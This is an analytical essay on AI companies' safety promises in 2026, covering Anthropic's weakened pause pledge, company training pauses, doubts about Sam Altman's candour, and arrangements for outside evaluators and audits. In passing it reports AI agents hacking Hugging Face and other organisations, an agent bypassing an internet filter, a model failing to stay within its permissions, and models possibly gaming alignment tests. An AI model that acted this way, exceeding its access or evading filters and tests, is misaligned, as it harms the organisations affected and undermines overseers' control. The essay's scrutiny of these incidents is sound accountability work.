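The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, is more recent and harsher. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, got a C, as did Google DeepMind, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

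The low grades are consistent with the higher White House scores because the experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough. A company that promised little and kept every promise could still fail. The experts had no fixed formula for weighing the evidence and, like Wang and colleagues, could not verify what companies said about themselves.

The institute also campaigns, and published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who opposes such a ban has reason to discount that indicator, but it is too small a part of the index to explain an F.

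The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

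The same four companies also once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, they gradually reversed those bans and began to seek defence partnerships. Anthropic kept two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract over them. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits, because a human made the final decision. If a company doesn't know how a customer used its model, it can't give the public much assurance that the customer respected its limits.

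### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic (2023) made its best-known safety commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that September. The policy set out AI safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs, that required stronger protection against misuse and theft as a model's abilities became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet its safety requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British proposals for similar policies, calls the pledge to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

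In its original policy, Anthropic also rejected the excuse that competitors were just as dangerous. In a footnote about measuring risk, it wrote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic did allow for loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

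Anthropic narrowed the policy well before it dropped the pledge. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In March 2025 it gave up that kind of promise, calling it unnecessarily complex. In May 2025 it activated the third level's safeguards for the first time. That same month it also narrowed the security they had to provide, so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came mostly from other sources, such as members of the public tricking a model into helping with weapons. That may be right, but a company that can change a standard in the month it first has to meet it is partly judging its own compliance.

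By then the exception for competitors had also grown. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote now said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how large the total risk was and press the US government to act.

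Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Two promises to delay survive, both of which depend on competitors and apply only to models that could greatly speed up AI research:

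- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

The first promise would require Anthropic to pause only while it had a lead, and a long enough pause would erase that lead. The second promise resembles the conditional pause that Michaël Trazzi's marchers want, but it commits Anthropic to matching other companies' safeguards, which might not require anyone to stop. A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from it.

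### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change mainly because one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating such work by the time models became dangerous enough to need it, but governments had moved slowly.

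Anthropic's thresholds had also turned out to be hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had more trouble persuading anyone else to act on such ambiguous results.

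These are good reasons to think the original pledge was badly designed, but weaker reasons to withdraw it, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. Anthropic's strongest argument is that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put it more bluntly, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023.

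Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later undo. But he says the policy always contained a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That describes the 2025 footnote well, but the 2023 exception required an extreme emergency, so someone who read only the original policy had less warning than he suggests.

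thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. He counts among the abandoned commitments one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky had not yet joined Anthropic when it made them. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. One of its reviewers' complaints is that retreats of this kind have undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

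There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge while it was in force. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed a few cases in which it had not fully followed its policy, though it thought none had put anyone at much risk. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Reporting a three-day delay is a sign that Anthropic was taking its rules fairly seriously, but outsiders only know about the failures it chose to report.

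The pledge also did some good before Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic says the policy forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks and traces parts of later laws in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. That is more honest than quietly ignoring the promise, or than defining the higher safety levels so loosely that anyone could meet them, an option Anthropic says it considered and rejected. But a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. People now have good reason to expect that Anthropic would revise other voluntary promises if they threatened its position,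 and to trust those promises less.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and by July it had reached version 3.4 of the policy. Amodei's November assurance that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely is weaker than the 2023 pledge, because the pledge tied that decision to published requirements.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also sometimes suspended work without having promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the second half of 2026, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

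OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) intended to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The pause was short and came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Because it applied to training, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models.

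Anthropic's suspension followed a similar pattern. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations prevents accidents during tests, but it also delays finding out what the models can do.

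OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In either case, OpenAI paused after its controls had failed, but it was responding to a much less serious event than the July hack. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a judgment it will make itself. The September reports gave no end date.

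Days later OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the clearest case of a company acting before customers came to harm. OpenAI also gave up a finished or nearly finished product in a fiercely competitive market, although nobody outside the company can say how much money it lost.

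Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra isn't on sale, but only OpenAI knows whether safety was the main reason. A pause in training is harder to observe because the data centres may still be in use for other work, so the public mostly has to rely on the companies' statements that the pauses happened. The evaluation organisation METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI isn't the only source of evidence for the reason behind the August pause.

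The August pause is weak evidence of sincerity. Almost any company whose agents had hacked another business would have stopped to look for the fault, if only for fear of lawsuits. The shelved release is somewhat better evidence, since a careless company might have shipped the model with a warning. But OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation by then, and a second public disaster would have been very expensive.

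Anthropic's November decision to delay its next main training run by six weeks was less obviously a reaction to an accident, and it came before the model existed. In early December it was too soon to tell whether the company would keep to the full delay, which is a small fraction of the pause that protesters want.

### What they tell lawmakers

A company that wants governments to regulate AI can show it by supporting actual bills. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments.

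OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most powerful models. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, which fits what Altman had told the Senate. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier request for licensing.

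Reuters reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company may have changed its mind after a summer of accidents, but a national law can replace stricter state laws with a weaker standard. The best test of OpenAI's sincerity is therefore whether it supports a bill that lets states set stricter rules.

Anthropic has backed specific bills more often. In August 2024 it told California's governor that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, although it had asked for many of the amendments that softened the bill. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a later California law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Supporting SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, because it had already been publishing a framework for two years. The same was true of its competitors, but they were less supportive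 of the bill.

Both companies' leaders are also connected to political spending, on opposite sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, the industry's network of political funds, which opposes state AI laws it considers too restrictive. He is spending his own money, so this doesn't establish OpenAI's policy, but a lawmaker who hears the company ask for regulation may reasonably wonder why its president is funding opponents of regulation.

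In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was a small sacrifice, equal to about five hours' revenue at the company's rate in the first half of 2026, but it was consistent with Anthropic's public statements. When Anthropic explained that same month why it had dropped its pledge to pause, it complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate". Others in the AI industry were spending heavily to maintain that climate.

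### The record in brief

The table covers only promises and the evidence about them, so it omits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the August 2026 pauses, which the companies had not promised in advance.

| Promise | Date made | Latest known state | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 companies: eight safety commitments to the White House | July 2023 to July 2024 | Companies had published evidence for 53% of the requirements, on average, by the end of 2024 | Outside scoring of the companies' own documents |
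| Anthropic: pause if it can't meet its safety requirements | September 2023 | Withdrawn in February 2026; two narrower promises depend on competitors | Successive versions of the policy |
| Anthropic: define the fourth safety level by the time it reaches the third | September 2023 | Withdrawn in March 2025, two months before it activated the third level's safeguards | Successive versions of the policy |
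| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause alone near certain danger levels | After September 2023 | Weakened or cancelled by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute's review |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: no military use | Before 2024 | Gradually reversed by 2026; Anthropic keeps two limits | Future of Life Institute's review |
| Anthropic: publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | February 2026 | First report published with the new policy | Public documents |
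| OpenAI: resume paused training only with additional safeguards | September 2026 | No end date in reports from late September | OpenAI's statements |
| Anthropic: delay its next main training run by at least six weeks | November 2026 | Too early to judge in early December | Anthropic's statement |

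## How does a leader's personal record affect belief in the company's statements?

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to resume its paused training only when it was confident in its safeguards. Nobody outside the company can observe that confidence, so people deciding whether to believe the promise have to judge whoever is making it.

A speaker's character matters a great deal without an outside check, but it can matter much less once a reliable evaluator confirms the claim. To take invented numbers, a listener might expect one chief executive's safety claims to be true 90% of the time and another's 60% of the time. Each announces that a new model has passed its safety tests, and an outside evaluator, who confirms 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, confirms both announcements. The listener should then be 99% sure of the more trusted executive's claim and 93% sure of the other's. The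 check shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to about five.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to provide a check of this kind. In 2023 it governed the whole company, and most of its members were independent and held no shares. On 17 November it removed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. After a staff revolt and pressure from Microsoft and other backers, OpenAI decided on 21 November to rehire him.

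Unlike the public, OpenAI's directors could see internal information and dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. If he misled them, their oversight was not a good reason to believe OpenAI's public statements.

After Altman returned, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had acted within its powers but had rushed and had not let Altman respond to its concerns. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

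Both sides can cite the summary of WilmerHale's review. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons, so the directors did believe Altman had not been candid. The summary includes no finding on whether they were right. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't see how the lawyers assessed particular conversations.

### The New Yorker investigation

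In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Altman complained about after the attack on his home. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that the two journalists interviewed more than 100 people. They also drew on about 70 pages of memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled in autumn 2023 from Slack messages and personnel records. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei also compiled memos while working at OpenAI.

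The allegation most directly related to safety is about events in late 2022. Farrow wrote that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Altman disputes or does not recall several events in the article, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

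This allegation should be easier to settle than a general complaint that Altman is manipulative. The panel's records would show which features it had approved, and the board's minutes might show what he claimed. His exact words would matter because the panel may have approved some features, and he may have meant only those.

A month later Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described a similar incident under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, accused Altman and others of betraying its charitable purpose. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her account concerns a different conversation, so it doesn't confirm Toner's, but together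 they make it harder to dismiss the claim that Altman gave false assurances about safety approval.

Toner's testimony suggests how these accounts could be consistent with WilmerHale's finding that the board was not acting on concerns about product safety. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A director could lose trust in someone over a false assurance without thinking the model itself was dangerous.

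### How good is the evidence against him?

OpenAI replied that much of the New Yorker article revisited old events through "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes sourced from people with clear agendas". PetaPixel's *Investigation Raises Serious Concerns Over Sam Altman’s Trustworthiness* quotes this reply and repeats some of the article's harshest judgments. Several of them are anonymous, including one from a former director who called Altman "unconstrained by truth". Some of the material was also old. Fortune (2025) had already reported that Murati was uncomfortable with Altman leading OpenAI towards AGI, and that Amodei and his sister Daniela had described his tactics as "gaslighting".

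The allegations against Altman are old but may still be true, and by mid-May several critics had testified under their own names. Sutskever confirmed that he had written to the board in 2023 about a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

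The complaint about agendas is more serious, because several of the critics now compete with OpenAI or have ties to someone who does:

| Critic | Form of the criticism | Reason to suspect bias | Reason to believe the critic anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | 2023 memo, confirmed under oath | Later founded his own AI company | Wrote it while still at OpenAI, and later backed Altman's return |
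| Murati | Sworn testimony | Runs an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab | Wanted Altman to remain chief executive |
| Toner | Sworn testimony | Lost her board seat when Altman returned | Held no OpenAI shares as an independent director |
| Shivon Zilis, former director | Sworn testimony about poor communication with the board over ChatGPT's release | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him | Says she raised concerns about Altman internally |
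| Amodei | Memos | Runs Anthropic | Compiled them before he had a company to promote |

Sutskever and Murati are the most useful witnesses because both supported Altman's return when staying silent would have helped to remove him. Sutskever said he was trying to save the company from destruction, and Murati feared it would fall apart. Neither acted out of renewed trust in Altman. A rival who only wanted to hurt him would probably not have mentioned supporting his return.

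In a blog post quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, Altman wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse" or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board. Someone who avoids conflict may tell each colleague what they want to hear, which would fit Murati's description without any plan to deceive. The motive makes little difference to people who rely on his word about safety, because the information may be wrong either way.

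OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the verdict does not clear Altman of dishonesty. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on the merits of the case, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

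### From the man to the company

Doubts about Altman should affect belief in OpenAI's statements much more when outsiders can't check them. Outsiders can read what the company publishes about its safety work, and by that measure OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies on the White House commitments. But only insiders know whether a safety board approved a model or why the company paused a training run. Testimony that Altman misreported safety approvals to his colleagues is directly relevant to statements of this kind.

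Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the New Yorker that Altman creates structures that limit him on paper, then "does away with" them when they would start to constrain him. OpenAI's weakening of its pledge to pause near certain danger levels seems to fit that description. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges too, so competition explains the change at least as well as Altman's character does, and replacing him might change less than his critics hope.

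Financial interests are easier to establish than character. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has a stake, including the fusion company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. These stakes give Altman reasons to want OpenAI to keep expanding, since a bigger OpenAI needs more chips and electricity, but they don't show that he misled anyone about safety.

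### Dario Amodei's changing message

Amodei has consistently warned that AI could be catastrophic, but he has softened his message about jobs. After predicting that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he began describing AI as a multiplier of output. Ma notes that Altman made a similar change, and that both men's companies were preparing to go public at the time. A forecast of mass unemployment makes hostile laws more likely, so both men had a financial motive to drop it. They might also have sincerely changed their minds after looking at the same evidence.

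In his August 2026 post on X, Amodei complained that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is because gloom gets clicks. He argued that his essays give equal space to risks and benefits. This is a fair defence against the charge that he only spreads fear, given his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, but it doesn't explain why his message about jobs changed. A clip can cut the qualifications around a forecast, but Amodei himself predicted the job losses.

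The phrase "multiplier of output" is also too vague to show whether Amodei has changed his mind. If AI lets each worker at a firm produce twice as much, the firm could sell twice as much with the same staff or the same amount with half of them. An interviewer could ask Amodei whether he still expects half of those jobs to disappear, and by when. If he does, he has changed only his emphasis, and if he doesn't, he could explain what evidence persuaded him.

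He kept warning about catastrophe as the listing approached, which is odd if he was simply trying to reassure investors. But investors may worry more about a political backlash over jobs than about extinction, and warnings of extinction could make the product sound powerful, so his consistency is only modest evidence of sincerity. He also said the "most accurate criticism" of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. That is a real concession, although a less damaging one than admitting to a safety failure.

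Amodei has a better record for candour than Altman on the public evidence, but nobody appears to have examined him as closely. Altman's former colleagues have testified about him under oath, and Farrow spent a year and a half investigating him. Amodei's former colleagues have not faced anything similar in public. A leader's honesty also does not guarantee that a promise will last, since Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause under Amodei, who has no reputation for deceit.

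### Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Musk's record is the least consistent with his warnings. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and launched xAI the same year. In court he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had suggested that control might pass to his children when he died. Altman is not a neutral witness, but Sutskever, who had accused Altman of lying, also said Musk's push for control "just felt aggressive".

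Demis Hassabis has said he would support a collective pause, but his statement is untested because the other laboratories have not offered one. Mark Zuckerberg has long dismissed the fear of an AI takeover, so critics cannot accuse him of building something he calls deadly. Judging leaders by whether their actions match their words therefore favours those who never gave a warning, and is a poor guide to which company is safest.

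### Do doubts about one leader help his rivals?

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said during the trial that it was "not looking good for any of them" and was unfortunate for an industry whose public image was already getting worse. Her comment is expert opinion, not based on any measurement. A rival could also plausibly benefit, since someone who stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Claude.

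Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people can tell the companies apart. Ortutay and O'Brien report that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area jury pool did not know who Altman was before the trial, even if they knew ChatGPT. Someone who learns only that the head of an AI company has been accused of lying has no reason to think better of his competitors. AI researchers and large business customers know the companies well enough to prefer one over another, so Anthropic has more to gain among them.

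The available ratings don't establish whether a leader's personal record affects belief in the company's statements. Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI in the Axios Harris ranking of brands, which might suggest that rivals gain when a leader's record is criticized. But the CNBC poll of young adults, published three months after the trial, put Altman slightly ahead of Amodei. On 6 May 2026, the day the court heard Murati's testimony, Morning Consult asked whether AI leaders were credible, and few respondents agreed that they were. Without an earlier poll asking the same question, that result can't show whether the trial or the New Yorker article damaged their credibility.

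An experiment could measure this effect. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read either a summary of the testimony about Altman or an unrelated article. Everyone would then rate the same safety statement, attributed to OpenAI for some and to Anthropic for others. If the testimony lowered belief in both versions, doubts about Altman would be spreading to the industry. If it raised belief in Anthropic's version, Anthropic would be benefiting from those doubts. The researchers could also tell half of the participants that an outside evaluator had confirmed the statement, to see how much Altman's record still mattered when people no longer had to rely on his word.

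## What would make a safety promise checkable?

A safety promise is checkable if someone outside the company can find out whether the company is keeping it. By late 2026, companies and lawmakers had four main ways to arrange this. A company could publish the results of its own safety tests, let outside evaluators work in its offices, or sign a voluntary accord with other companies, which had no legal force. Lawmakers could require audits.

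| Device | Who checks | What they may see | Who pays them | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | The company, though anyone can read the results | Readers see what the company publishes | The company | Bad publicity, unless a law also requires publication |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists whom the company picks | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Donors or the company | The evaluators can say so publicly, subject to redactions |
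| Audits required by law | Auditors who meet the law's conditions | Whatever the law entitles them to see | Often the company, as with financial audits | Whatever penalty the law sets |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | No rule | No rule | No legal consequence |

### Published test results

OpenAI planned to publish two reports with each new model, one on its capabilities and one on its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anyone can check whether OpenAI publishes the reports, but checking their accuracy is much harder. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, complains in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

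Even an honest report can mislead. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game those tests. She also thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could prove false. An outsider can check a claim that a model failed all 50 tasks in a hacking test much more easily than a statement such as "We believe the risk is low".

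An outside reviewer can add to a company's own risk assessment. For Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the section on AI systems that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have struggled to reach that second conclusion, because METR had seen extensive internal data.

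### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic had kept much of that promise by 15 October, when it announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

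METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its inspectors.

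Amodei made a real concession in September when he wrote that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it, as the top of the post disclosed (METR, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

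OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Its terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. OpenAI decides which employees the team may speak to. The team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff talk to each other.

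Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the programme and approves of the partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics made similar complaints about access.

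OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. That is a fair reason to start with limited access. But evaluators who can speak only to approved staff would hardly feel like employees, so by late November OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators can still do useful work. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within that run.

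Restrictions on conversation matter because staff can tell an evaluator where to look. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

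### Can the public check the evaluators?

When an evaluator sees everything but can publish little, the public has to trust a second organisation. This happened with METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

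Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said the study began before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it.

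His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason not to show them to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could confirm METR's reading without revealing anything to competitors. The companies do have some reason to fear leaks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems, though METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information.

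Money can also compromise an evaluator. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update. Anthropic will pay its other main evaluator, Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic is probably too small a customer for Accenture to depend on, but the partnership gives Accenture an obvious reason to be lenient. In a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, more than 200 researchers opposed such ties and asked for protection against retaliation.

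Donations don't make METR fully independent either, because it can't evaluate a company that stops inviting it. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last. Reuters reports that they praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. A legal right of access would solve much of the problem, because evaluators would no longer depend on invitations.

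Better access would not fix the limits of the tests themselves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to draw conclusions about other settings from test results. Still, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. Outside evaluators are therefore more useful for finding particular dangers than for certifying that a model has none.

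### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Anthropic backed it, along with transparency bills in California and New York, according to The Decoder. A company can withdraw its own policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it can't repeal a law or cancel a legally required audit to avoid embarrassing findings.

However, companies release new models so often that an auditor who comes once a year may be examining models they have already replaced. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its procedures over the year, but it can't stop a dangerous release between audits.

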